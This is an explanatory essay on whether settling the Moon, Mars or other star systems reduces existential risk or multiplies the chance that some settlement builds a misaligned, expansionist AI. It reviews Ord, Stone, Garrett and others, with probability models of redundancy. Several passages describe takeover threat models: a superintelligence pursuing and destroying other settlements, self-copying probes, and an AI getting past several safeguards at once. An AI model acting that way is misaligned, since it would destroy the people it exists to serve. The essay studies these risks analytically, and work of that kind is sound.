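# Space settlement and the risk that any one settlement builds a misaligned, expanding AI

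## Why settling other worlds is thought to protect humanity

Space settlement means founding permanent human communities beyond Earth, whether on the Moon, on Mars or in large orbital habitats. One of the oldest arguments for it is that a disaster that killed everyone on one world would leave people alive on another. In the 1950s the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke warned that humanity, confined to Earth, had too many eggs in one basket. *The goodness of being multi-planetary*, from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, defends this concern. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that every civilisation must become spacefaring to survive in the long run. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX, gives the same reason for wanting a city on Mars.

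Artificial intelligence is one of the dangers that people hope to escape by settling other worlds, but some writers think more settlements would increase the risk, since each is another place where somebody could build an AI that takes over all the rest. Few people have written about this, and much of what exists is forum posts and replies.

An existential catastrophe is an event that kills humanity or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count, even if humanity survived. Existential risk, an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the chance of such a catastrophe. A settlement is a self-governing community away from Earth that can survive without supplies from it.

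An AI transition is the period in which a society first acquires AI far more capable than people and comes to depend on what that AI does. Superintelligence is the most capable form of such AI, greatly exceeding the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and would reject, while expansionist AI seeks resources or control beyond the place where it was built. An AI can have either trait without the other. A misaligned AI might wreck its own settlement and never leave, and an expansionist AI might be doing what its makers asked.

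### The arithmetic of insurance

Let N be the number of self-governing settled places, including Earth. Suppose that each has the same chance p, in any given century, of a local catastrophe, meaning one that destroys that place and no other. Suppose also that these catastrophes are independent, so a catastrophe in one place doesn't change the chance of one elsewhere. Because independent chances multiply, the chance that two particular places are both destroyed in the same century is p × p, and the chance that all N are destroyed is p^N.

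If someone survives, they can rebuild the places that fell, and the next century starts again with all N. The table shows this for p = 10%, a number invented for illustration.

| Settled places (N) | Chance of losing all of them in a century | Average wait until that happens | Chance that humanity survives ten centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 centuries | 35% |
| 2 | 1% | 100 centuries | 90% |
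| 3 | 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | 99% |

If the assumptions hold, each added world divides the risk by ten. According to a weaker claim in the Oxford Uehiro Centre post, a second world would at least halve the total risk.

Self-sufficiency is the assumption settlers would find hardest to meet. If towns on the Moon and Mars need medicines or machine parts from Earth, whatever destroys Earth also kills them a few years later, so having three places leaves the risk at 10%. Christopher Lankhof's *Security Among The Stars* (2022), an essay on how settlement would change each of the main existential risks, makes the whole benefit conditional on self-sufficiency. Lankhof also notes that more resilient settlements are harder to make profitable. A commenter on his summary replies that self-sufficiency is a matter of degree, because a colony that could outlast a pandemic on Earth and then make a couple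 of trips home could repopulate the planet without being fully independent. That seems right for temporary disasters, but not for one after which settlers could never return to Earth.

This protection depends heavily on survivors being able to resettle places that fall. Suppose the three places each still face a 10% risk per century, but survivors never rebuild. After ten centuries, each place has a 65% chance of being gone, and the chance that all three are gone is about 28%, compared with 1% when survivors rebuild.

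How much settlement protects humanity also depends on whether disasters strike each world independently. If half of the 10% risk came from disasters that strike every settled place at once, no number of settlements could bring the risk below 5% a century, because extra worlds reduce only the other half.

### Which risks distance helps with

The case for settlement is strongest for asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The philosopher David Thorstad, otherwise a sceptic, grants in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that such events are exceedingly unlikely to strike two planets in quick succession. But natural risks are small to begin with. An average mammal species lasts about a million years, so the natural risk to humanity is probably not much above one in a million per year, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre post. That is about 1 in 10,000 per century. The best-known estimates in the field,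 from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), are also 1 in 10,000 for natural risk over the next century, and 1 in 6 for existential risk from all causes.

Thorstad bases his objection on that gap. If settlement removed every natural risk, Ord's total would fall from 16.67% to 16.66%. Thorstad allows that settlement might also help with climate change, which Ord rates at 1 in 1,000, but removing that risk too would still leave about 16.6%. Nearly all the rest comes from things people might do or make, especially engineered diseases and misaligned AI. These are Ord's personal estimates, and nobody can check them against a record, but Thorstad's point holds unless the natural share is hundreds of times larger.

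Settling other worlds is also thought to give some protection against war and disease. A spacecraft quarantines its passengers during the trip, and a weapon aimed at Mars has to cross the distance between the planets. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a forum reply to Thorstad, Matthew Rendall (2024) adds that distance removes reasons for fighting as well as means. He suggests that Bolivia and Bhutan do not go to war because they have so little to do with each other. But the political scientist Daniel Deudney, to whom Rendall is also replying, warns that energy weapons might one day cross the inner solar system about as fast as missiles now cross the Earth.

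How well settlement protects against disease depends a good deal on intent. A pathogen that escaped from a laboratory and killed within weeks would be detected before the next ship landed. A deliberate attacker can allow for the length of the voyage, and Thorstad doubts that people able to kill everyone on Earth would fail to get their pathogen to the neighbouring planets. Ord treats both war and disease as correlated between worlds, so that either one on one world makes it somewhat more likely on another. Settlement still helps when the correlation is only partial, but the chance of losing every world is higher than p^N.

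### Misaligned AI

In *The Precipice*, Ord calls the risk from unaligned AI "almost completely correlated" across planets, meaning that if it strikes one, it will probably strike them all. His only other example of such a risk is vacuum collapse, a hypothetical event in which space shifts to a more stable state and the change spreads outward at the speed of light, destroying everything it meets. He concludes that settlement is useful but cannot make humanity safe by itself.

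Ord does not explain in the passage why he groups AI with vacuum collapse. One possible reason is that software can travel as a signal, and an AI that had taken over Earth could use Earth's industry to pursue the other settlements. Rendall quotes the passage and disputes it, arguing that some settlements would cut off contact. Lankhof agrees with Ord and lists rogue AI among the hazards that spreading to other planets does not affect.

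Thorstad reaches a similar view while asking whether existential risk, if it is high now, will soon drop to a very low level and stay there. Many people who work on existential risk hope it will, and they give settlement as one reason to expect the drop. Thorstad finds it hard to picture a superintelligent machine that controls all life on Earth but is "stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists". This is more a rhetorical question than an argument. He needs to show only that settlement on a feasible scale will not cut the risk manyfold within a few centuries, so there could still be a smaller benefit, or a much later one. He accepts that settlement could help in the distant future, when people living light years apart might have years of warning before a catastrophe arrived. The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) holds out this prospect in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option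 for humanity*, but Thorstad replies that it is many millennia away.

Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, is more confident that distance would protect humanity. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare in the universe?* (Garrett, 2024) starts from astronomers' failure to find any sign of other technical civilisations. One explanation is a "great filter", a barrier that almost no civilisation gets past, and Garrett proposes that AI is that barrier. On optimistic assumptions about how often life and intelligence arise, the number of civilisations sending radio signals in the galaxy is about 0.01 times the number of years each one lasts. If superintelligence ends them after 100 to 200 years, only one or two exist at any time, and we would expect the silence. The calculation shows that his hypothesis fits the silence,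 but it is not evidence for the hypothesis, since rarer life would explain the silence equally well.

Garrett thinks a civilization could get through the filter by settling several worlds before superintelligence arrives. He thinks AI is so dangerous because people and machines share one limited space. If people lived on widely separated worlds and one fell to a misaligned AI, the others might survive and learn at once from the failure. He also suggests using some worlds as isolated test beds, where researchers could study advanced AI without putting everybody at risk.

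Garrett does not explain why an AI that had taken one world would stay there. Elsewhere in the same paper, he says that a machine civilisation would be especially well adapted to space and could spread through the galaxy. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), which shares much of Garrett's picture but expects machine-run civilisations to expand, points out that even mild goals, such as preserving knowledge, can make it rational to send probes to other stars. Settling other worlds is a good hedge against a misaligned AI that stays on its own world, but against one that expands, Garrett can offer only distance, and his own remarks about machines in space suggest that distance would give little protection.

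None of these writers points out that the formula p^N is also based on the assumption that a lost world is empty and survivors can resettle it. A hostile superintelligence would still occupy the world it had taken, so survivors elsewhere could not just move back in. Even if the AI never left that world, losses would accumulate from century to century, as they did in the example without rebuilding.

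### How far off settlement is

Garrett himself thinks the hedge will probably come too late for Earth, because superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a lasting presence on other worlds may take many decades or even centuries. No self-sustaining settlement exists off Earth, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

Musk has the most ambitious plans. BGR's *Elon Musk Has Shifted SpaceX's Focus From Its Mars Base* reports that on 8 February 2026 he announced SpaceX would build a "self-growing city" on the Moon before attempting one on Mars. He expects the lunar city to take about ten years and the Martian one about twice as long, with work on Mars beginning in five to seven years. He put the Moon first because ships can leave for it every ten days and arrive in two, while the planets line up for a Mars voyage only every 26 months, according to NDTV's *Moon Before Mars?*.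 In July, dpa-AFX's *SpaceX Targets Moon And Mars Colonies With AI Robots* (2026) reported that he still planned self-sustaining settlements on both. Kovac (2026), in *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, describes what he told investors in August, after SpaceX posted a $542 million quarterly loss on its launch business.

His dates deserve little weight. He once aimed to send rockets to Mars by 2018 and people by 2024, and by BGR's count about half the launches of Starship, the rocket these plans depend on, had ended in explosions. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years to build. An American executive order of December 2025 sets nearer and smaller goals. It calls for a return to the Moon by 2028 and the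 first pieces of a permanent outpost by 2030, but an outpost that depends on cargo from Earth would not increase N.

AI is part of the lunar plan from the start. According to NDTV, SpaceX means to use AI from xAI, which Musk recently merged into it, to develop data centres in space and robots that can build much of the city with very little human help.

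## The argument that each added settlement is another chance of disaster

People easily confuse two claims about settlement and AI. The weak claim is that living on several worlds gives little or no protection against a misaligned AI. Ord, Thorstad and Lankhof all hold some version of it. The strong claim is that each new settlement makes the loss of every world more likely. Someone who accepts only the weak claim can still favour settlement because it helps protect against asteroids, but the strong claim adds a danger to weigh against that benefit.

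### The weak claim: AI could follow people to Mars

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and head of the AI company DeepMind, reportedly put the weak claim to Musk in person. Business Insider's *Elon Musk invested in Deep Mind after its founder told him that* (2023) repeats the story from the New York Times. In Gizmodo's version, Hassabis was touring SpaceX shortly after the two met at a conference in 2012. Musk told him that a colony on Mars would let people escape overpopulation and other dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan was sound unless superintelligent machines followed the colonists and wiped them out too. According to Business Insider, Musk had not considered this possibility and was speechless. He later invested in DeepMind. Windows Central's *DeepMind Thinks AI Will Do All the Work* reports Hassabis's own account, in which he dates the conversation to 2014 and gives his reply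 as "What if AI was the thing that went wrong?"

The remark doesn't explain why the machines would follow. In an online discussion of Musk's plans, apparently from late 2012, one commenter pointed out that if Musk could get to Mars, a superintelligence easily could, and that it would be foolish to leave a technological civilisation next door that might interfere with its goals. Another argued that even an AI that cared only about a single green button on Earth would want control of anything that might one day threaten the button. Human survivors would be a particular threat because they could build a rival AI.

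Other commenters suggested ways an AI might destroy Earth but never reach Mars. An AI that gives little weight to the distant future might use all its resources on Earth and ignore a colony that could threaten it only decades later. An AI's takeover might start a nuclear war that destroyed its chances of reaching space. A badly flawed AI might kill everyone on Earth with one well-designed virus, then break itself with a mistaken change to its own code. Any delay in reaching Mars would also give the colony time to prepare.

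A sceptic answered that hoping an AI would overlook a Mars settlement is like hoping it would overlook people dressed in green, and nobody recommends wearing green for safety. The comparison is too harsh, because attacking Mars takes rockets and months of travel, and plenty can go wrong on the way. Still, most of the ways the settlers could escape depend on the AI being short-sighted or incompetent.

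So the weak claim is probably right if it means "little protection" and too strong if it means "none". Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten of the AIs that destroyed Earth would also destroy a colony on Mars. If the risk of an AI destroying Earth were 10%, the colony would reduce the risk of losing everyone to 9%. But this assumes that the colony never builds a superintelligence of its own.

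### The premises of the strong claim

People usually make the strong claim in a sentence or two. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. There are many settlements, and each governs itself.
2. Each of them can build a superintelligence.
3. Each one that does so has some chance of building a misaligned, expansionist one, and these chances are at least partly separate.
4. Such an AI can reach the other settlements and defeat them.
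5. Nobody stops it in time.

If all five hold, humanity is more likely to lose everything as the number of settlements grows, even if the chance at each settlement is small. For illustration, if each settlement had a 1% chance of building a misaligned, expanding AI, the chance that at least one did would be about 10% with ten settlements and 63% with a hundred.

The number of settlements would matter much less if they did not govern themselves. A hundred towns under one authority could share one AI programme and one set of safety rules, so a new town would not add another attempt. New settlements would also add no attempts if only Earth had the chip factories and power stations that superintelligence needs. The weak claim would still hold in both cases, because an AI from Earth could follow people to Mars.

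The third premise can fail in two ways. A settlement that learned how to build a safe superintelligence could share the method with the others, which might bring the chance of failure at each later settlement close to zero. Or every settlement might run a copy of the same AI. If the copies all went wrong together or not at all, a hundred settlements would face the same risk as one.

If an AI could not reach or defeat the other settlements, both claims would fail. A misaligned AI would then be a local catastrophe, and added settlements would again serve as insurance, although nobody could resettle a world that a hostile AI still held. An AI that could defeat the others might still be stopped. Inspectors might find the project before its builders finished it, or the other settlements might see the AI's ships leave and destroy them on the way.

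The strong claim is easier to reject than the weak one because it depends on all five premises, while the weak claim depends only on the last two, applied to an AI built on Earth.

### Who has made the strong claim

An early version of this argument appears in the same discussion of Musk's plans. One commenter imagined that cheap spaceflight arrives this century but advanced AI does not. The commenter argued that if somebody built a hostile AI centuries later, it could still catch up with human settlers however far they had gone, because machines can withstand harder acceleration, travel faster and multiply more quickly between voyages. This is the weak claim. The commenter added that more settlements would probably raise the chance that somebody built such an AI, so settling space could increase existential risk.

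Several writers took up a related question in the spring of 2015, after the journalist George Dvorsky published a list of ways in which humanity could wreck the solar system. The researcher Anders Sandberg, in *The end of the worlds*, asked which threats could destroy a civilisation that lived on many worlds. He ruled out most explosions. The energy of a blast spreads over an ever larger sphere, so the distance at which people can survive it grows only with the square root of the energy:

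r = √(E / 4πe)

Here E is the total energy and e is the most energy per unit area that people can survive. Doubling the blast's reach takes four times the energy, and only something on the scale of a supernova could kill all life across interstellar distances.

A threat that copies itself has no such limit. Sandberg concluded that whatever ends an interplanetary civilisation will most likely have to sustain or copy itself, cross space and move towards people who flee. A smarter threat can be more effective, and he named hostile AI as one example. He doubted that machines that began copying themselves by accident would be fit for space, unless they arose from machinery that already moved through it. He worried more about machines deliberately designed to spread. A superintelligence could design them itself, even if its makers never meant it to leave home.

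Sandberg did not claim that more settlements bring more risk. The science-fiction writer Charles Stross came closer to that claim in an essay answering him. Hanson (2015) called the essay recent in *Beware general visible prey* on 19 April of that year. Stross imagined a von Neumann probe, an automated spacecraft that can refuel, repair and copy itself. The journalist Ryan Cooper summarises how it would work in *Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*. On reaching a star, the probe takes the planets apart and turns them into a swarm of computers that run on the star's light. The computers search nearby planets for signs of life, such as oxygen or radio signals. When they find a planet with such signs, they fire lasers at it, using the star's whole output. The beam could destroy an Earth-sized planet in less than an hour from hundreds of light years away.

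Stross was trying to explain why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations. He called the aliens who build such probes "griefers", a gaming term for players who enjoy spoiling the game for everyone else. His point that one civilisation has to release such a probe only once also applies to human settlement.

Hanson, an economist, doubted that griefers could explain the silence. He expected some of them to try growing rapidly across the region they controlled, and he thought rival griefers would have little chance of stopping them once enough of these attempts succeeded. His argument is a good reply to Stross's puzzle about aliens, but the expansion it describes would still threaten anyone living in its path.

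### Stone's version

Jordan Stone makes the strong claim most fully in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), which he wrote as a doctoral student. He credits Stross with the idea that one colony among many is enough to cause disaster. Stone considers star systems rather than Mars, and any catastrophe that could spread across the galaxy, whether it comes from AI, self-replicating machines or physics. In his view, dispersal makes a single disaster less likely to kill everyone, but it also makes government harder and multiplies the independent groups that could start a disaster nobody survives.

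Stone thinks that building a superintelligence may always be an existential risk, even if somebody in another star system has already solved alignment and built a well-behaved one. He doubts that the well-behaved superintelligence could defend everyone from a hostile one, because he thinks destruction has always outpaced defence and construction. For example, nuclear weapons can destroy within an hour a country that took thousands of years to build. He is especially worried about an AI with no interest in its own survival.

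Stone's example is an AI that somebody builds to end suffering on an astronomical scale. He considers the wish to end such suffering the most likely motive for starting a galactic catastrophe. Such an AI might be doing exactly what its makers asked. If so, better alignment techniques would not remove the danger, and counting only misaligned AIs would leave out the case that worries him most.

His best guesses, as he calls them, are a 100% probability that superintelligence is possible and an 80% probability that it would end a galactic civilisation once somebody had set it going. For self-replicating machines his figures are 100% and 75%. By "possible" he means that the laws of physics allow it, which few people in this debate would deny about superintelligence. None of these figures is an estimate of how likely a given settlement is to build a hostile AI, so we cannot use them to work out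 how much risk each settlement adds.

The 80% also depends on how much the AI already controls. In one version of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, any superintelligence could use all the other dangers on Stone's list, while in the other version only an AI with more resources than a single star system could. An AI that had just taken over one town on Mars would have far less than that. Lukas Finnveden, replying to Stone, disputes the 80% because he expects defenders to have the advantage.

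Stone argues that if such catastrophes are possible, then over enough time and enough star systems the chance that somebody triggers one is effectively 100%. When readers asked about the word "probably" in his title, he said he apparently meant just over 50%. The two figures can be consistent, because only the first is conditional on the catastrophes being possible.

Michael St Jules makes a related criticism in a comment on Stone's post. He suspects that Stone treats events as more independent than they are, and compares the situation to tossing a coin without knowing whether it is fair or has heads on both sides. If tails means disaster, repeated tosses will eventually bring disaster if the coin is fair, but never if it has two heads. Similarly, if there were a 40% chance (an invented number) that no AI could ever conquer a prepared settlement, adding settlements could push the risk of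 losing all of them towards 60%, but never past it. Each settlement that got through its AI transition safely would also be some evidence that the next one would.

Ord replied to Stone on the day the post appeared. He had made only the weak claim in *The Precipice*, but in his reply he agreed that settling more star systems also creates more opportunities for a catastrophe that strikes them all. With 100 billion settled systems, humanity would face 100 billion centuries' worth of that risk every century.

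Ord had long thought that a common constitution could keep settlements from attacking each other, but he admitted he had not noticed that accidents would multiply even if every settlement was well coordinated and meant no harm. He added a simple numerical model in which risk first falls and then rises as planets are added. His agreement carries some weight because he wrote *The Precipice*, one of the best-known books on existential risk. However, he limited it to risks that nobody can defend against, such as vacuum collapse, and did not say whether AI is one of them.

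### People or governments

Another participant in the discussion of Musk's plans said that the chance of somebody building a dangerous AI depends on how many people are working on AI, not on how many settlements they work in. If a thousand researchers move from Earth to Mars and continue the same work, the number of researchers stays the same.

One reply was that more settlements mean more people, and therefore more AI researchers. The person who gave this reply added that a colony on Mars might not raise the total population on the relevant timescale. Even if it did, the reply would support the objection, because the danger would then come from population growth, and a baby boom on Earth would be just as bad. Someone else suggested that harsh conditions speed up technology, as the Second World War did. That could make an AI transition happen sooner, but it's weak evidence for what settlers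 on Mars would do.

The commenter who had made the strong claim gave a better answer. A single community on Earth has some chance of agreeing to hold back an AI until people are confident that it is safe, and of policing anyone who wants to rush ahead. Scattered groups with long journeys between them and no interplanetary police would find this much harder. They might even race to get their own supposedly safe AIs running before a dangerous one arrived from another planet. If so, separate governments would make more attempts, and each attempt would be more dangerous because it was rushed, so the same thousand researchers could be a greater danger spread across ten worlds than on one.

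Ord reached a similar view in his reply to Stone, who had listed both a larger population and wider dispersal as sources of risk. Ord was inclined to think that population alone does not have the same effect as extra star systems. A well-governed star system is safer than its most irresponsible or unlucky citizen would make it, because the government can restrain that person. A galaxy with nobody in charge may be only as safe as its most irresponsible or unlucky system, which would make this a weakest-link risk. Doubling the population of one system therefore need not double the chance that it starts a galactic catastrophe, but doubling the number of self-governing systems might double the overall chance, since any one of them could decide that avoiding the risk was not a priority.

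Ord offers this as a model without evidence, but it answers the objection. It also makes Earth look less like a single place, because Earth has nearly two hundred governments with no authority over all of them, and companies in several countries are developing advanced AI. If Earth has ten independent groups that could each build a superintelligence, and each has a 1% chance of building one that takes over everything (both numbers are invented), the risk is about 9.6%. An eleventh group on Mars would raise it to about 10.5%, whereas counting Earth and Mars as one place each would suggest that the risk nearly doubles.

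On the other hand, governments on Earth can inspect, sanction and threaten each other, which would be much harder across interplanetary distances, so the group on Mars might be more dangerous than any of the ten on Earth.

The risk also depends on how many people it takes to build a superintelligence. If it takes a huge data centre and thousands of staff, a competent government can find and control the project, so the risk depends roughly on the number of governments. But if one person could eventually do it with cheap equipment, no government could be sure of stopping every citizen who tried, and the number of people would matter.

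## How the arithmetic of dispersal reverses

Having many settlements can protect humanity or endanger it, depending on how many have to fail before everyone dies. Humanity survives local disasters as long as one settlement does. But if a disaster that starts in one settlement can destroy all the others, humanity survives only if no settlement ever starts one.

Economists' names for these two situations come from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer on public goods, which benefit everybody in a community no matter who provides them. Economists had usually assumed that a community gets the sum of what its members contribute, but Hirshleifer pointed out that some public goods work differently. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much the whole community gets. A sea wall is like this if each family looks after its own stretch, because the water comes in at the lowest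 point. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If several laboratories are looking for a vaccine, everybody can use the best one they find.

Settlements on other worlds offer best-shot protection against asteroids, because only one has to survive to repopulate the rest. An AI that could conquer every settlement from any one of them would be a weakest-link risk, because every settlement would have to avoid building it.

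The difference is large even when each settlement is equally likely to fail. Suppose each of three settlements has a 10% chance of a disaster this century. If the disasters are local, the chance of losing everybody is 0.1%. If any one disaster would spread to all three settlements, the chance is 27%. With ten settlements, the chance is one in ten billion if disasters are local and 65% if they spread.

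### Ord's model

Settlers would face both kinds of disaster at once. Ord combines them in a simple model, which he posted in June 2025 as a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Each planet has a constant chance p per century of a local catastrophe and a constant chance g of starting a spreading one. All these chances are independent. If any planet survives the century, its people restore the planets that fell. The chance of losing everything in a given century is then about

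p^N + N × g

Here p^N is the chance that every planet suffers its own local catastrophe in the same century, and N × g is roughly the chance that at least one planet starts a catastrophe that destroys them all. N × g overstates this chance because it counts a century twice if two planets start catastrophes in it. The error hardly matters while N × g is small, but with very many planets we need the exact form, 1 − (1 − g)^N.

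Ord sets p at 10% and g at one in a million, and says he chose these numbers arbitrarily. He discusses the cases of one, two, six and a million planets. The other rows of the table use the same assumptions.

| Planets (N) | Chance that all fall separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001% | about 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0002% | about 1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.0006% | 0.0007% |
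| 7 | 0.00001% | 0.0007% | 0.00071% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost zero | 63% | 63% |

At first, each new planet divides the risk by about ten, as it did when every catastrophe was local. The seventh planet is the first to raise the total risk. It lowers the risk by 0.9 millionths because it is another backup, but raises it by one millionth because a spreading catastrophe could start there.

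Risk is therefore lowest with six planets, but it falls much faster up to that point than it rises afterwards. With a thousand planets, the risk is more than a hundred times the minimum but still only a hundredth of the risk on a single planet. Humanity would need about 105,000 planets to face as much risk as it did on one. So on Ord's numbers, fear of catastrophes that spread is no reason to oppose a city on Mars. The model supports limits on settlement only if the aim is to settle a large part of the galaxy, or if g is thought to be much higher than one in a million.

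### When another settlement stops helping

To find the safest number, we can compare the risk with N settlements to the risk with one more. The extra settlement lowers the chance that all of them fall separately from p^N to p^(N+1), which is a reduction of p^N × (1 − p). It also adds g. So another settlement lowers the total risk only while

p^N × (1 − p) > g

With Ord's numbers and five settlements, the left side is nine in a million, so a sixth settlement is worth adding. With six settlements, it is 0.9 in a million, which is slightly too small to justify a seventh.

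If g were a thousand times higher, at 0.1%, the safest number of settlements would fall from six to three. The total risk per century would be 1.2% with two settlements, 0.4% with three and 0.41% with four. With p at 10%, each tenfold increase in g lowers the safest number by only one.

The lowest risk that humanity could reach would change much more, rising about 570-fold, from 0.0007% to 0.4% a century. About 106 settlements, rather than 105,000, would be as dangerous as one. If g were above about 9%, even a second settlement would increase the risk. Ord allows for something like this in his worst case, in which the added risk cancels any expected benefit from settling other star systems.

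The safest number of worlds also depends on p. A value of 10% a century is high if settlement is meant to protect against asteroids and volcanoes, because the natural risk to humanity is nearer 1 in 10,000 per century. If natural disasters were the only local catastrophes, a second world would remove almost all of that risk, and with g at one in a million, a third would do more harm than good. Even the second world would be worth having only if its chance of starting a spreading catastrophe were below 1 in 10,000 a century. Five or six backups would make sense only if worlds quite often destroyed themselves without harming their neighbours, perhaps through nuclear war.

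### The same problem in engineering

Engineers studied this trade-off long before anyone applied it to planets. Gell, Okuno and Shinofuji (1976) credit Barlow, Hunter and Proschan with working out the best number of spare units for a system whose units can fail in two ways.

Suppose, as a simple example, that any one of several switches can turn on a pump. Each extra switch makes the pump less likely to fail to start, because the others still work if one sticks in the off position. But it also makes the pump more likely to fail to stop, because a single switch stuck in the on position keeps it running whatever the others do.

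The political scientist Scott Sagan uses jet engines to explain the problem, in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. He was writing about whether extra guards make nuclear sites safer. An extra engine can keep an aircraft in the air if the others fail, but it can also blow up or start a fire that destroys them. For his example, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines.

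Suppose also that each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented number) of failing on a flight. The chance of losing the aircraft is then 0.1% with one engine, 0.08% with two and 0.12% with three. Two engines would still be safest if each engine were much less likely to fail. According to Sagan, Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines rather than three or more.

Sagan's example favours fewer backups than Ord's model because four in ten of Sagan's engine failures spread to the other engines, whereas a planet in Ord's model is 100,000 times more likely to suffer a local catastrophe than to start a spreading one.

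Boeing could work from the records of real engines, but Sagan warns that in more complex systems it is often difficult to know when to stop adding safety devices, because very rare events are so hard to predict. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives an example of how wrong such predictions can be. In July 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded. The two wing engines still gave enough thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems that worked the controls, even though each had its own pumps, power sources and fluid supply. The aviation industry had considered the loss of all three impossible, so no pilot had trained for it.

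Those engineers were judging a machine they had designed and that airlines had flown for years. Nobody has comparable experience of settlements with superintelligent AI, so an estimate of g for one deserves very little trust. We therefore cannot say with any confidence what the safest number of settlements would be.

### An AI transition that happens only once

Ord's g is a risk that returns every century. An AI transition may be different, because a society might go through it only once. If a settlement builds a safe superintelligence that then stops anyone there from building a dangerous one, the settlement no longer threatens the others.

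Let q be the one-off chance that a settlement's AI transition produces a misaligned, expansionist AI, and suppose for now that such an AI always takes every other settlement. Each settlement gets through safely with a chance of 1 − q. If the transitions are independent, all N get through with a chance of (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one goes wrong, and everyone is lost, is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

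The table uses an invented q of 1%. Its last column gives the value of q that would keep the total risk at 1%.

| Settlements (N) | Total risk if q is 1% | q needed for a total risk of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 9.6% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 | 63% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | about 1 in 100,000 |

When the acceptable total risk is small, each settlement's share is roughly that total divided by the number of settlements. A 1% chance of disaster might seem tolerable to a single society that expected great benefits from AI. If a thousand societies each took that chance, a disaster somewhere would be almost certain.

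Ord does a similar calculation for risks that return every century. If humanity settled 100 billion star systems and wanted to keep the total risk at 1% a century, each system would have to keep its own risk to one in ten trillion. He thinks reaching 1% a century might not be very hard within a few centuries, but he is less sure that one in ten trillion is possible.

Nobody could confirm by experience that settlements were meeting such a standard. If a thousand settlements completed their AI transitions without a failure, that would show with 95% confidence only that q was below about 0.3%. Showing that q was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 transitions without a failure. Even that evidence might be misleading, because a failure would leave nobody to record it.

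Aircraft engineers have a similar difficulty. Downer explains that American regulators require a safety-critical part of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use, a rate far too low for anyone to verify in a laboratory. Engineers reach such figures by multiplying probabilities. If a part fails one time in 10,000 and so does an independent backup, both will fail together one time in 100 million.

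A settlement could try to protect its AI transition in the same way. If it had five safeguards that each failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together one time in 100,000, which would meet the standard for a thousand settlements. But the failures might not be independent. Unlike a faulty engine part, a misaligned AI might try to get past all five safeguards, and a method that worked against one could well work against the others.

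Ord adds that only the objective probability has to be so low, and people can be much less certain than that about whether they have achieved it. Suppose a thousand settlements use the same design for a safe superintelligence. The design is either flawless or has a hidden fault that causes disaster 1% of the time. If it has the fault, at least one of the thousand will almost certainly fail, so the total risk is about the same as the chance that the fault exists. To keep the total risk to 1%, people would therefore have to be 99% sure that the design is flawless. This is demanding, but a careful society might manage it.

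### One-off and recurring risk

Founding another settlement would add the risk q once but add protection in every later century, so the best number of settlements depends on how far ahead people look. Suppose that p is 10% a century and q is 1%, both invented numbers. Over ten centuries, the chance of losing everyone is about 11% with two settlements, 3.9% with three and 4.0% with four, so three is safest. Over a thousand centuries, five is safest, and that chance is about 5.8%.

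If each settlement faced the 1% risk every century, the total risk per century would be about 11% with one settlement, 3.0% with two and 3.1% with three, so two would be the safest number over any period. With three settlements, a one-off risk of 1% each comes to about 3% in total, however long they last, but a 1% risk each per century would accumulate to 26% after ten centuries and 95% after a hundred.

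It is unclear which kind of risk AI would be. If Stone is right that a new superintelligence is dangerous even in a galaxy that already has a safe one, the risk returns whenever somebody is able to build another. It could also return if people resettled a world after a local catastrophe and had to develop advanced AI there again. So even if each transition is a one-off, the total risk depends on how many transitions ever happen, which could be many more than the number of settlements at any one time.

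### Surviving indefinitely

Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, ask how many backups an entity would need to have some chance of surviving for ever. The entity can be anything that copies itself, and the same mathematics applies to settlements. No fixed number is enough. If six settlements each face a 10% local risk per century, all six will fall in the same century only about once in a million centuries, but given endless time this will eventually happen.

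If N(t) is the number of settlements in century t, the chance of surviving every century is

(1 − p^N(1)) × (1 − p^N(2)) × (1 − p^N(3)) × …

This product stays above zero only if the sum of the risks for all the centuries, p^N(1) + p^N(2) + p^N(3) + ..., is finite. N must keep growing for that to happen, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that slow, logarithmic growth is enough.

Suppose N(t) is the logarithm of t to base a. Then p^N(t) equals t^b, where b is the logarithm of p to the same base. The sum of t^b over all centuries is finite when b is below −1, which happens when a is smaller than 1/p. If p is 10%, a must be smaller than 10. The sum is therefore finite if people add one settlement each time humanity's age in space grows fivefold, but not if they wait until it has grown twentyfold.

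For example, suppose humanity had one settlement for four centuries, two for the next 20 centuries, three for the next 100, four for the next 500, and so on. Humanity would have about a 44% chance of surviving local catastrophes forever, and after a million centuries it would still have only nine settlements. With one extra settlement throughout, the chance would be about 92%.

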